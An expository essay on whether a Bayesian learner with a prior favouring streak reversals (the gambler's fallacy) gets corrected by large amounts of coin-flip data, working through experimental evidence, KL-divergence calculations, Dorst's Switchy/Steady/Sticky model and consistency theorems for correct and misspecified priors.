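# Can the Gambler's Fallacy Survive Large Amounts of Data in a Bayesian Learner?

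## The gambler's fallacy as a prior belief

The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that streaks in an independent process will reverse more often than they do. A process is independent when earlier outcomes do not affect the probability of the next one. After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, for example, the chance of heads is still one half, and someone who thinks tails is "due" commits the fallacy. The opposite error, expecting streaks to continue more often than they do, is called the hot-hand belief, after basketball fans' faith in players on a scoring run.

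Psychologists usually trace the gambler's fallacy to what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called belief in the law of small numbers. People think that even a short sample should resemble the population it comes from, so they expect heads and tails to balance within a handful of flips. Economists and philosophers have since asked what happens to this belief in someone who otherwise reasons as a Bayesian, starting with degrees of belief in various hypotheses and revising them by the rules of probability as observations come in. A long record of coin flips is evidence against the fallacy because it contains no surplus of reversals, but whether it corrects the belief depends partly on what the learner believed at the outset.

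### How strong the expectation is

Some of the most detailed measurements of the gambler's fallacy come from asking people to make up random sequences. In a 1997 study by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, subjects wrote out sequences of 150 heads and tails meant to look like coin flips. *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) converts the frequencies of four-flip strings in those sequences into implied probabilities. For instance, the chance of heads after three heads is the frequency of HHHH divided by the combined frequency of HHHH and HHHT.

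| Last three flips | Implied chance of heads | Implied chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| THH | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| HTH | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| HHT | 48.7% | 48.7% |

The other four histories are mirror images, so three tails imply a 70% chance of heads. Balance could explain the bottom row, since heads is still ahead after HHT and a second tail would even the count. On average, the subjects switched about 60% of the time, which agrees with the rate that people in other experiments consider typical of a random coin. Older flips also mattered, but less than recent ones. Changing the latest flip from heads to tails raises the implied chance of heads by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the flip before it and 9 for the third-to-last.

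Rabin and Vayanos treat these figures as beliefs, which assumes that a person who writes heads after HHH 30% of the time also thinks heads has a 30% chance there. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked people directly for the probabilities and weakly rewarded accuracy. Their participants were 104 customers of a Pittsburgh food court and 308 Berkeley students, and the students' instructions stated that the coin was fair. The students' average answer for heads was 44% or 45% after a single head and 35% to 38% after nine. The median answer was 50% throughout, and 44% of the students gave 50% every time. Of those who did not, two thirds never went above 50%. So only a minority of the students held the fallacy, though it was by far the most common error. It was also weaker than the production data suggest, since the students' average answer after nine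 heads was about the same as the rate at which Rapoport and Budescu's subjects wrote heads after three.

Recent papers disagree about whether the gambler's fallacy reflects a belief at all. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, showed truly independent sequences to 750 online workers. Workers who had to name the next outcome leaned towards reversals, but those who gave probabilities showed no detectable lean. The paper concludes that the fallacy arises when people turn a probability into a choice. If so, there would be no mistaken probability for data to correct. Two reanalyses of the same data dispute this. *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the two kinds of answer differ, but finds that the stated probabilities also lean towards reversal, and lean further as the streak grows. *A Gambler's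 Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* reaches the same conclusion and adds that a version of Rabin and Vayanos's model fits both kinds of answer reasonably well. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2023) had already found that people expected reversals from a random mechanical device with a fixed 50% rate, and did so more strongly in yes-or-no choices than in probability ratings. Most likely, people's probabilities do lean modestly towards reversal, and forced choices exaggerate the lean.

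Benjamin and colleagues raise a further difficulty for their own theoretical tradition. Their participants expected heads and tails to balance even among flips chosen at random from a sequence. When told that five flips chosen at random from ten were all heads, the students put the chance of heads on another random flip at 37%, about the same as after five heads in a row. Their estimate hardly changed when the sequence was a million flips long. A coin that corrects itself from one flip to the next would not behave like that. The participants' answers were also inconsistent. Their beliefs about streaks implied that nine heads in ten flips should be at least twenty times as common as ten heads, but their direct estimates made it about ten times as common. No single model of the coin yields both answers. A Bayesian learner with a mistaken prior is therefore an idealisation of the people in these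 experiments, and what follows concerns the idealised learner.

### A learner who expects switches

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin and thinks the switch probability s, the probability that a flip differs from the one before, is 0.6. Its true value is 0.5. The learner's 0.6 is close to the average in Rapoport and Budescu's data, though the learner is simpler than their subjects and looks back only one flip.

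Rabin and Vayanos measure the same thing on a different scale. Their reversal parameter, α, measures how strongly good luck makes the believer expect bad luck, and it is zero if the believer thinks draws are independent. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, a learner with s = 0.6 expects an average of −0.2 on the flip after a head, so α is 0.2. In general, α = 2s − 1 for this learner. Rabin and Vayanos also settle on about 0.2 for the effect of the latest outcome, and they multiply the influence of older outcomes by roughly 0.7 for each step back.

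One can rewrite any sequence of coin flips as its first outcome followed by a record of switches and repeats. HTTTHHT becomes heads, then switch, repeat, repeat, switch, repeat, switch. The first flip and the record together give back the whole sequence. If the coin is fair, each flip differs from the last with probability one half, whatever the earlier flips were. The switches are therefore independent fair events, like flips of a second coin with "switch" on one side and "repeat" on the other. The learner mistakenly thinks this second coin is biased. To learn about reversals, it only has to learn one number, the rate at which the second coin lands on "switch".

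(The simplification does need a fair coin. If heads came up 70% of the time, a switch would have probability 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, and the switches would no longer be independent. It also needs a learner with a one-flip memory. Somebody who believed the whole of the table above would need a separate switch probability for each recent pattern.)

Bayesian learning about s has three ingredients. The prior is the learner's distribution of belief over values of s before any flips. The likelihood of a value is the probability that it assigns to the flips that in fact occurred; for k switches in m transitions it is

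½ × s^k × (1 − s)^(m − k),

where the ½ is for the first flip. Only the two counts matter, and the order of the switches is irrelevant. The posterior is the distribution of belief after the flips, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood. For two rival values the rule takes a convenient form: the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 99% to s = 0.6 and 1% to s = 0.5. Each repeat multiplies the odds on independence by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each switch multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the coin comes up heads four times in a row, the three repeats raise the probability of independence from 1% to about 1.9%, so the streak is mild evidence against the belief that makes tails seem due. The learner still gives tails a 59.8% chance on the fifth flip.

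### What the prior leaves out

The support of a prior is the set of models that the learner treats as possible, so that data can raise their probability. For a finite list of models, it contains every model with a probability above zero. When the models form a continuous range, a value is in the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. For example, a learner who spreads belief evenly over all values of s between 0 and 1 has 0.5 in the support, even though that exact value has a probability of zero. Rabin and Vayanos use the term in this sense.

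The learner who gives independence a 1% prior has the true process in the support but thinks it unlikely. Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, defends a prior of this general type. His learners divide their belief among "Switchy", "Steady" and "Sticky" hypotheses, on which streaks respectively tend to reverse, make no difference, or tend to continue. They average the three hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their confidence in each. Dorst thinks it reasonable to start out unsure because many everyday processes are not independent. Even a coin tossed and caught by hand has about a 51% chance of landing with the same side up as when it started. He also rejects reserving the word "fallacy" for people who know that the outcomes are independent, because anyone who knows that already knows that a switch is no more likely after a streak.

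A learner might instead be sure that s lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and spread belief evenly over that interval. This learner is uncertain how strong the reversals are but has ruled out in advance that there are none. Such a prior is misspecified, meaning that its support excludes the process that generates the data. Kevin He's *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) shows that a misspecified prior can still allow many models. His agent sees draws in two periods and tries to learn the fundamentals, the unknown features of the source, which here are the means of the two draws. In one version, the agent considers every pair of means possible, but every model in the prior includes the same expectation of reversal. The true reversal parameter is zero, so the prior excludes the true model.

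In the extreme case, the learner is certain that s = 0.6, and Bayes' rule leaves that belief unchanged whatever flips it observes. But a learner can be certain about reversals and uncertain about everything else. Rabin and Vayanos's agent has what they call a "dogmatic" belief that α is a particular positive number, which rules out independence. It is still uncertain about the average of the process, its variability and its persistence, and learns about them by Bayes' rule.

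These learners make nearly identical forecasts for the second flip. The one that puts 1% on independence gives a switch a probability of 0.599, and the other two give it 0.6. They differ in how they would respond to evidence, which no single forecast reveals.

Expecting reversals does not by itself make a prior misspecified. *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* (Noor and Payró, 2026) formally defines a belief in mean reversion without assuming an objective random process that the belief could get wrong. Expecting reversals is a feature of the learner's opinions alone, while misspecification is a mismatch between those opinions and the world. Economists have mostly modelled expected reversals and misspecification together. Kevin He does so because field studies find that the bias persists in very experienced people. Dorst objects that such models start from an error and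 never explain it.

### How much one flip tells the learner

The speed at which flips count against a wrong value of s depends on how far its forecasts lie from the true probabilities. The standard measure is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler: the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true process over a model, when the data come from the true process. For a true distribution P and a model Q it is

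D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

with the sum running over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive whenever they differ. For the coin there are two outcomes, switch and repeat, each with a true probability of one half, so that

D = ½ ln(0.5/s) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − s)) = −½ ln(4s(1 − s)).

At s = 0.6, the product 4s(1 − s) is 0.96 and D is about 0.0204 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). In terms of the reversal parameter α, D is −½ ln(1 − α²), or roughly α²/2 when α is small. Refuting a mistaken belief half as strong therefore takes about four times as much data.

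A nat of evidence multiplies the odds between two models by e, about 2.72. At 0.0204 nats per flip, one nat takes 49 flips on average. These factors compound, so the odds shift exponentially as flips accumulate. A learner who gives independence a prior probability of one in a million and puts the rest on s = 0.6 would reach even odds after about 680 flips of typical data. After 1,000 flips, the odds would favour independence by roughly 730 to one.

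| Switch probability believed | Divergence per flip (nats) | Flips per nat | Flips to shift the odds a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 34,500 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 199 | 1,375 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 49 | 338 |
| 0.70 | 0.0872 | 11 | 79 |

The row for 0.55 is closest to the Berkeley students, whose average chance of heads after one head was about 45%. Someone who believed every line of Rapoport and Budescu's data would lose about 0.033 nats per flip, more than the one-flip learner with s = 0.6, because their forecasts after a run of three would be far off.

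These figures are all averages, and short samples vary widely around them. A hundred transitions favour independence by about two nats on average, but about one time in seven they include 56 or more switches, and the evidence then favours s = 0.6. With a thousand transitions, the evidence favours s = 0.6 less than one time in a thousand.

If independence lies outside the support of a learner's prior, data cannot raise its odds above zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The learner can still use data to distinguish among the models within the support. The best-fitting of these, also called the pseudo-true model, is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a learner who allows only values of s between 0.55 and 0.65, it is s = 0.55, which still predicts too many switches.

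### What would count as a correction

Which of these learners a very large dataset corrects depends on whether correction means learning the true model, and so no longer believing in reversals, or only making accurate predictions. A learner can predict accurately without the true model. Rabin and Vayanos describe an investor who watches a mutual fund's returns, which are in fact independent, and who never doubts that any one manager's luck will reverse. If this investor can come to think that a new manager takes over every period, the investor expects no manager to stay long enough for a reversal, and the forecasts become exactly right.

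Someone who misunderstands how flips depend on one another may still correctly estimate fundamentals such as the coin's overall bias. In a companion paper, *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, Noor and Payró (2026) model the fallacy as belief in a coin whose bias shifts with its history so as to correct itself. They prove that a learner with this belief never rules out the true parameter, which is a weaker guarantee than finding it. A quantity may also be unidentifiable, meaning that different values of it can imply the same distribution of the observed data. More observations of the same kind then cannot settle its value, even for a learner whose prior excludes nothing. When every flip is observed, the switch probability s is identifiable because each value implies its own long-run frequency of switches, so whether the fallacy survives depends entirely on the prior.

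## Priors that leave room for independence

A learner who gives independence a positive prior probability, and who sees and remembers every flip, eventually becomes almost certain that the flips are independent. When the learner considers only finitely many models, the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers.

### The argument for a finite list of models

Take the learner who puts 1% on independence and 99% on s = 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at every flip, so on a logarithmic scale it adds to them. If Λ is the log odds of independence, then after m transitions

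Λₘ = Λ₀ + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ,

where X is ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.223 for a repeat and ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 for a switch. The starting value Λ₀ is ln(1/99), or about −4.6.

With a fair coin, the X's are independent and take each value half the time, so their mean is 0.0204, which is the KL divergence of s = 0.6 from the truth. By the law of large numbers, the average of the X's converges to this mean with probability one, so in the long run the log odds rise by about 0.0204 per transition. Their typical deviation from this trend grows only with the square root of m. After 10,000 transitions, the log odds are expected to have risen by 204 from the prior's −4.6, with a standard deviation of about 20.

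If the learner has several wrong models, each has its own sum of this kind, and each one's odds against the true model shrink to zero. If there are finitely many, their total odds also shrink to zero, so the probability of the true model approaches one. This step may fail with infinitely many wrong models, because infinitely many quantities can each shrink to zero while their sum does not. The proof also fails if the true model starts with a probability of zero, which makes Λ₀ minus infinity, or if a rival model implies the same distribution of flips, which makes the slope zero.

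### How long a small error lasts

Slightly wrong beliefs last longest because the slope shrinks with the square of the error. When the average evidence against such a belief reaches 1,000 to 1, roughly half of learners still have weaker evidence. The last column below uses a normal approximation to estimate how many flips it takes for 95% of learners to have evidence of at least 1,000 to 1.

| Wrong switch probability | Flips for average evidence of 1,000 to 1 | Flips for 95% of learners to have it |
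|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 340 | 800 |
| 0.55 | 1,375 | 3,250 |
| 0.49 | 34,500 | 81,500 |

The bottom row is a slight hot-hand belief that a reasonable person might hold. Someone who has read that a coin lands the same way up as it started 51% of the time, and who starts each toss with the coin the way it last landed, should think that s is 0.49. At one flip every five seconds, 34,500 flips take 48 hours. An experiment that Dorst cites recorded 350,757 flips, about ten times as many. The long wait does the learner little harm, since its forecasts are only one percentage point off.

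The error fades more slowly if the learner spreads belief over a continuous range of values for s than if it considers only two models. For example, the learner's prior for s might be a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, centred on 0.6 and carrying as much weight as 100 earlier observations. The forecast of a switch is then (60 + switches seen) divided by (100 + transitions seen). With typical data, it falls to 0.509 after 1,000 transitions and 0.501 after 10,000. The error is roughly proportional to 1/m, whereas with two models it shrinks exponentially.

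### From a list to a continuous range

Three classical theorems extend the result beyond finite lists, and each puts a different condition on the prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof of the oldest, which Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose the true parameter is drawn from the learner's prior, and the observations are independent given that parameter. If the parameter is identifiable, the posterior concentrates around the true value with probability one. The theorem applies to the record of switches because the switches are independent once s is fixed.

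The theorem's weakness is that it covers only a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability one. Critics have pointed out that a learner who is certain of a single value satisfies the theorem and is still wrong whenever another value is true. Miller answers that a well-chosen prior leaves few exceptions. With finitely many unknown numbers, for example, a prior density that is positive everywhere confines the exceptions to a set of zero volume. Miller concedes, though, that one cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular value is an exception.

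That matters for the gambler's fallacy because the question is about one value, s = 0.5. A learner who spreads belief evenly between 0 and 1 gives that exact value a probability of zero, so Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee that this learner will find it. If the learner puts any positive probability on exactly 0.5, the guarantee applies, because the set of values where the theorem can fail has zero prior probability and so cannot include 0.5.

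In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts rather than parameters that does not require independent observations. It assumes absolute continuity, which means that the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, including events that concern the whole infinite sequence. If this condition holds, the largest difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, over all events in the entire future, shrinks to zero. A learner who gives the true process a 1% probability always meets the condition, because its probability for any event is at least 1% of the true probability.

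A smooth prior does not meet the theorem's condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two agents who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first one expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, and both have smooth priors over the coin's bias. The frequency of heads is certain to settle at exactly 0.65, but each agent gives that event a probability of zero. The theorem therefore does not apply, although the agents plainly learn. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. The largest gap between the probabilities they give any event in the coin's whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem ensures that it keeps falling. The largest gap between either agent's probabilities and the true ones stays at one forever, but only because of the event about the exact frequency.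 Nobody could ever bet on that event, and the agents' forecasts still converge for the events that people could bet on.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem applies to the smooth prior. *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* (2021) states that, for every ε above zero, the prior must give positive probability to the models whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε. (The theorem also requires that statistical tests can separate the truth from models outside its neighbourhood, a condition that is met when s is the only unknown.) For a fair coin, these models are roughly the values of s within √(ε/2) of 0.5. An even spread of belief gives this interval positive probability for every ε, so the learner's probability that s lies within any given distance of 0.5 approaches 1 as data accumulate. A learner who allows only values of s between 0.55 and 0.65 fails the condition when ε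 is below 0.005.

A learner who lets each flip depend on the whole history in any way has infinitely many unknowns, which makes open-mindedness harder to define. As Miller notes, David Freedman showed in 1963 that even a prior that looks sensible can then fail for a very large set of possible truths. Freedman and Persi Diaconis went further in 1986, showing that the posterior can fail to settle near the truth even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, in the loose sense of models that assign roughly the right probabilities. Schwartz's condition is stricter because KL divergence heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something that sometimes happens. A learner who only has to find one switch probability, or choose among a few models, does not have this problem.

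### How an open-minded learner can lean towards reversal

The theorems establish what the learner eventually believes, but not what it expects before then. A learner with a one-flip memory and a prior symmetric around s = 0.5 has no systematic bias toward expecting reversals or repeats, because its estimate is as likely to land above one half as below. Dorst argues that learners with slightly richer hypotheses do, on average, expect too many reversals until the data have made them nearly certain of independence.

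In Dorst's main simulations the chance of a switch depends on the length of the current streak. On the Switchy hypothesis it is 58% after a single outcome and rises by eight points with each repeat, to 90% after a streak of five or more. The Sticky hypothesis is the mirror image, with a chance of a switch that starts at 42% and falls to 10%. Dorst calls these "5-step-90%" chains. Steady always gives 50%, so the learner's weighted average comes to

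P(continuation) = 0.5 − c × [P(Switchy) − P(Sticky)],

where c is 0.08 times the length of the streak, up to a maximum of 0.4. The learner therefore expects a reversal exactly when it finds Switchy more probable than Sticky, even if it thinks Steady by far the most probable of the three. With 40% on Switchy, 40% on Steady and 20% on Sticky, it gives a streak of three a 45% chance of continuing.

Dorst starts a group of learners with a third of their belief on each hypothesis and shows each learner a different sequence from a Steady process. After 150 outcomes, their average confidence in Steady is about 95%. Most of the remainder is on Switchy, so on average they give a streak of three about a 49% chance of continuing. In a summary posted after the paper, Dorst starts the learners with 25% on Switchy, 50% on Steady and 25% on Sticky. After 50 outcomes, the averages are 14%, 83% and 3%, and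 the learners give a switch a 51.4% chance on average.

Splitting a sequence into runs of identical outcomes shows where the imbalance comes from. Each completed run multiplies the odds of Switchy against Steady, and of Sticky against Steady, by a factor that depends only on the run's length. For example, a run of two is a repeat at streak length one followed by a switch at streak length two, so it multiplies the odds of Switchy against Steady by (0.42/0.5) × (0.66/0.5), or 1.11.

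| Length of run | Share of runs from a fair coin | Factor for Switchy against Steady | Factor for Sticky against Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.04 | 1.34 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 2.41 |

Every run shorter than six counts against Sticky, and 31 runs in 32 are that short. Runs of one or two, the most common lengths, count slightly in favour of Switchy, and only long runs count heavily against it. A little under half of all 50-flip sequences contain no run of six or more. Suppose an unremarkable record of 51 flips has fourteen completed runs of length one, seven of length two, three of length three, two of length four and one of length five. A learner who began with a third of their credence on each hypothesis would now have 69% on Steady, 31% on Switchy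 and 0.3% on Sticky. Only 27 of the 50 transitions were switches, barely more than the 25 expected from a fair coin.

A long streak can lead these learners to expect a continuation, because the streak is itself evidence for Sticky. After 50 outcomes, Dorst's learners on average put the probability of a continuation at 48.8% after a streak of one, 47.7% after three and 61.8% after eight. He counts this as a success, since several experiments have found that people move from gambler's to hot-hand predictions as a streak grows. The pattern fits less well with the answers of Benjamin and colleagues' Berkeley students, which on average still favoured tails after nine heads in a row. Dorst points out that people are slower to expect continuations from familiar processes, and his learners are also slower when they have seen more data. But more data also bring the learners' forecasts closer to 50%.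 So with full memory, the model can delay the switch to expecting continuations only by making the earlier lean towards reversal smaller, whereas the students' lean was large at long streaks.

### Whether the evidence really is lopsided

When Dorst posted a summary of the argument online, some readers objected that Switchy and Sticky must have the same KL divergence from Steady, because they depart from 50% by equal amounts. Dorst replied that the effect occurs only in chains where the next outcome depends on at least the previous two. His example is a Switchy process whose chance of a switch is 55% after a single outcome and 60% after two or more identical outcomes in a row.

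He is right that one-step chains show no effect. Replacing every switch in a sequence with a repeat, and every repeat with a switch, turns a one-step Switchy process into a one-step Sticky process but leaves a fair coin fair. Data from a fair coin must therefore affect both hypotheses equally on average. This argument does not work for hypotheses about streaks, because the exchange turns a long streak into a long alternation, and alternations have no special role in either Switchy or Sticky.

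The readers were still right about the divergence, and for longer chains too. The relevant average is over flips of a fair coin, whose streaks have the same lengths whichever hypothesis the learner is testing. After each streak, a hypothesis with switch probability s loses −½ ln(4s(1 − s)) on average, which is the same for s and 1 − s. Both of Dorst's chains lose about 0.085 nats per flip. His paper plots a larger divergence for Sticky, but the formula it gives averages over sequences that Switchy and Sticky would generate, rather than over the fair-coin flips the learner sees. Sticky comes out further from Steady on that measure because it generates more long streaks, where its forecasts are furthest from 50%.

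Dorst's simulated averages can still be correct, because equal average log odds do not imply equal average confidence. Sticky's log odds fall slightly on nearly every run and occasionally rise a lot, while Switchy's stay about level on most runs and occasionally fall sharply. Once a hypothesis has a probability near zero, another sharp fall in its log odds barely changes its probability. Average confidence therefore depends mainly on the learners who still seriously doubt Steady. Most of them have seen unusually few long streaks, so Switchy remains plausible to them. Dorst's other explanation, that Steady and Switchy produce more similar-looking data than Steady and Sticky do, describes this better than the KL divergence does.

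The correction also limits Dorst's claim that most of his learners, as well as the average one, will lean towards reversal. When the coin is fair, the log odds between Switchy and Sticky have no drift, so by the central limit theorem about half the learners in a very long experiment will find Switchy likelier and about half will find Sticky likelier. A clear majority leans towards reversal only in short records. In long ones the average learner still leans that way, but only within the shrinking probability that the flips are not independent.

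Other readers complained that the asymmetry comes from the choice of chains. If the chance of a switch depended on how long the outcomes had been alternating, instead of on the length of the current streak, switches and repeats would trade places and the result would be exactly reversed, so the average learner would lean towards continuation. One reader also asked why the learners consider a coin that favours reversals but not one that favours heads. Considering such a coin would make the learners less inclined to expect a reversal, since a run of heads makes a bias towards heads more likely.

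Dorst replies that the result survives many changes to the set-up. He lets the learners be unsure whether the long-run frequency is 45%, 50% or 55%, whether the departures from 50% build up to 60%, 75% or 90%, and whether they take three, five or seven steps to do so. He also tries chains that track the balance of recent outcomes, as the odds in a deck of cards do. In every case, average confidence in Sticky falls faster.

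These checks answer the question about a biased coin, at least for modest biases. They do not answer the complaint about alternation, because all the variants make the probabilities depend on streaks or on the balance of recent outcomes. Dorst's better defence is that real mechanisms usually work this way. Decks run out of red cards, tired players miss, and successful people attract further success, whereas it is hard to name an ordinary process that responds to how long its outcomes have been alternating. If this is right, the asymmetry reflects the world, and a learner could reasonably build it into a prior. But the asymmetry then depends on an assumption about which mechanisms are common, and Bayesian learning alone does not produce it.

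### Whether the lean is a fallacy

Readers objected most strongly that these learners make no mistake. Suppose that Switchy, Steady and Sticky really do occur with the probabilities in the learner's prior. Then no other way of forecasting from the same outcomes does better on average, and when the learner gives a switch a 51% chance, a switch follows 51% of the time. The learners' tendency to expect a switch looks like an error only because the simulation is restricted to cases in which Steady is true. If it were restricted to Switchy cases instead, the same learners would expect too few switches.

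Dorst accepts the mathematics but replies that the answer depends on what "gambler's fallacy" means. He says there is little evidence that real people commit it if the term means an irrational expectation, and that it is not a fallacy if the term just means expecting switches. The disagreement is mostly about this definition. Dorst's learners do expect more reversals than occur when the process is independent, so they commit the gambler's fallacy in the descriptive sense, though they do not reason badly.

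The dilemma leaves open whether real people's priors look like this, especially for coins. One reader thought it ridiculous to give Switchy or Sticky a probability of one third for a coin toss. The 51% figure for tossed coins is a good reason to doubt exact independence, but Dorst's main chains depart from 50% by as much as 40 percentage points. The prior makes a large difference. A learner that started with 98% on Steady and 1% on each alternative would have under 0.5% on Switchy after the 51-flip record above. After a streak of three, it would give a switch a 50.1% chance, which is too small a lean to explain the students' answers.

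Dorst's model also predicts a larger lean in people's yes-or-no predictions than in their stated probabilities. *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* detected no lean in the stated probabilities, but the reanalyses of its data did.

Even with a prior split into equal thirds, a learner who remembers everything has almost lost the lean toward the gambler's fallacy after 150 outcomes, and Dorst grants that most people have seen far more coin tosses than that. To explain why the fallacy persists, he also assumes that people remember only summaries of what they have seen.

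## Priors that rule out independence

A learner who has ruled out independence can still learn from a fair coin. Each flip shifts probability towards the models that predicted it better, and in the long run almost all of it goes to the learner's models that are closest to the truth. Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. How much this helps a learner who believes in reversals depends on which models the prior includes.

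### Berk's theorem

Berk considered a learner whose models may all be wrong. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability eventually lies within a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which contains the best-fitting models in the prior's support.

For a finite list of models, the proof resembles the one for a learner who allows independence, except that the best-fitting model takes the place of the true one. Let s* be the best-fitting switch probability and s any other value on the list. After m transitions, the log odds of s against s* have changed by a sum of m independent terms, each with a mean of D(s*) − D(s), where D is the KL divergence from the truth. This mean is negative because s* is closer. By the law of large numbers the sum falls without limit, and the odds of s against s* shrink roughly in proportion to

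exp(−m[D(s) − D(s*)]).

If the list includes the true process, then s* is that process, D(s*) is zero, and the theorem reduces to ordinary convergence. Otherwise, the speed of convergence depends on the gap between two divergences. A model that predicts badly can survive any amount of data if every other model on the list predicts worse.

For a continuous range of models, the law of large numbers applies to each value of s separately, but the averages must also settle at a similar speed across the range. Otherwise, a few distant models could keep a high likelihood for a long time by luck. This problem does not arise for a learner with one unknown switch probability, kept away from 0 and 1. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes Berk's conditions as fairly restrictive. They also required independent observations.

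The theorem does not determine what happens when several models tie for best. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them, and the same can happen with a coin.

### Three learners and a fair coin

In the simplest case, the learner is certain that the switch probability is 0.6. The prior's support contains only that model, so it is the best-fitting one available, and the learner never changes this belief.

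A learner who spreads belief evenly over values from 0.55 to 0.7 does better, because the best-fitting value in that range is 0.55. If exactly half the transitions are switches, its forecasts change as follows.

| Transitions seen | Forecast chance of a switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 55.4% |
| 10,000 | 55.05% |

The data remove more than half of the original error, but the remaining five percentage points are permanent. The learner also becomes more and more certain of its wrong answer. After 10,000 transitions it is almost sure that s is very close to 0.55, although that value implies about 5,500 switches and the learner has seen 5,000, a shortfall of ten standard deviations. The learner has to attribute this shortfall to chance, because every other value it allows would make the shortfall even less likely.

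The fallacy persists because of the lower limit of 0.55, rather than the conviction that the coin favours switches. Someone who spread belief evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 would also be certain of some tendency to reverse, since exactly 0.5 would have a probability of zero. But that tendency could be arbitrarily small, so the forecasts would approach 50% as data accumulated.

The strangest case is a learner who allows only s = 0.4 and s = 0.6, which are both 0.0204 nats per flip from the truth. Each switch adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.4, and each repeat subtracts as much. With a fair coin, the log odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, and their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of transitions. After 10,000 transitions, a typical surplus of 100 switches or repeats gives log odds of about 40 in one direction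 or the other. A learner who starts at even odds needs a surplus of only 12 to be 99% sure of one value.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse the same case with heads in place of switches and call it the fair-coin paradox. They wanted to know why Bayesian methods in biology often assign probabilities near 1 to evolutionary trees, sometimes to trees that contradict each other. A fair coin's switches behave like fair flips, so the paper's figures apply here unchanged.

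| Transitions seen | Chance that the learner is less than 99% sure of either model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

A random walk of this kind also keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every level in both directions. The learner will therefore at some point be 99% sure that the coin favours switches (the gambler's fallacy), later 99% sure that it favours repeats (the hot-hand belief), and so on forever. The changes of mind become rare, though. The arc sine law, a standard result about random walks, implies that about half of such learners never return to even odds during the second half of a long record. After a million flips, an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that a learner had settled.

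This learner's forecasts get worse with experience. At even odds it correctly gives a switch a 50% chance, but after enough data its forecast is nearly always about ten percentage points off. Shalizi's blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives a similar example where observations come from an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The learner there thinks they all come from one of the curves but does not know which. Its first forecast matches the true distribution, and more data then moves its forecasts towards one curve or the other.

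Learners can also become confident in the worse model when the two models are nearly tied. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6, so learners eventually favour it. But after 1,000 observations, 14.8% of learners are more than 99% sure of 0.6. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1% for all sample sizes from 36 to 11,611. This mistake arises only when the models err in opposite directions. If the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, learners come to favour 0.42 without it, because the coin switches far more often than either model predicts and extra switches favour 0.42.

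### A less responsive learner can do better

The learner choosing between 0.4 and 0.6 could forecast perfectly by continuing to give them equal probability. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that a learner can reach this balance by departing from Bayes' rule. After each observation, the learner calculates the Bayesian posterior but moves only a fraction of the way towards it. The fraction shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance like 1/n, which is slow enough that learning never stops.

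If a full Bayesian puts 90% on s = 0.6, its posterior after one more flip is 93.1% if the flip is a switch and 85.7% if it is a repeat. The average is 89.4%, so there is a small pull towards the middle, but the random part of each step overwhelms it. The cautious learner takes ever smaller steps, which averages out the randomness and leaves the pull. Its forecasts converge to the best mixture of its models, which here is an equal split that gives a switch a 50% chance.

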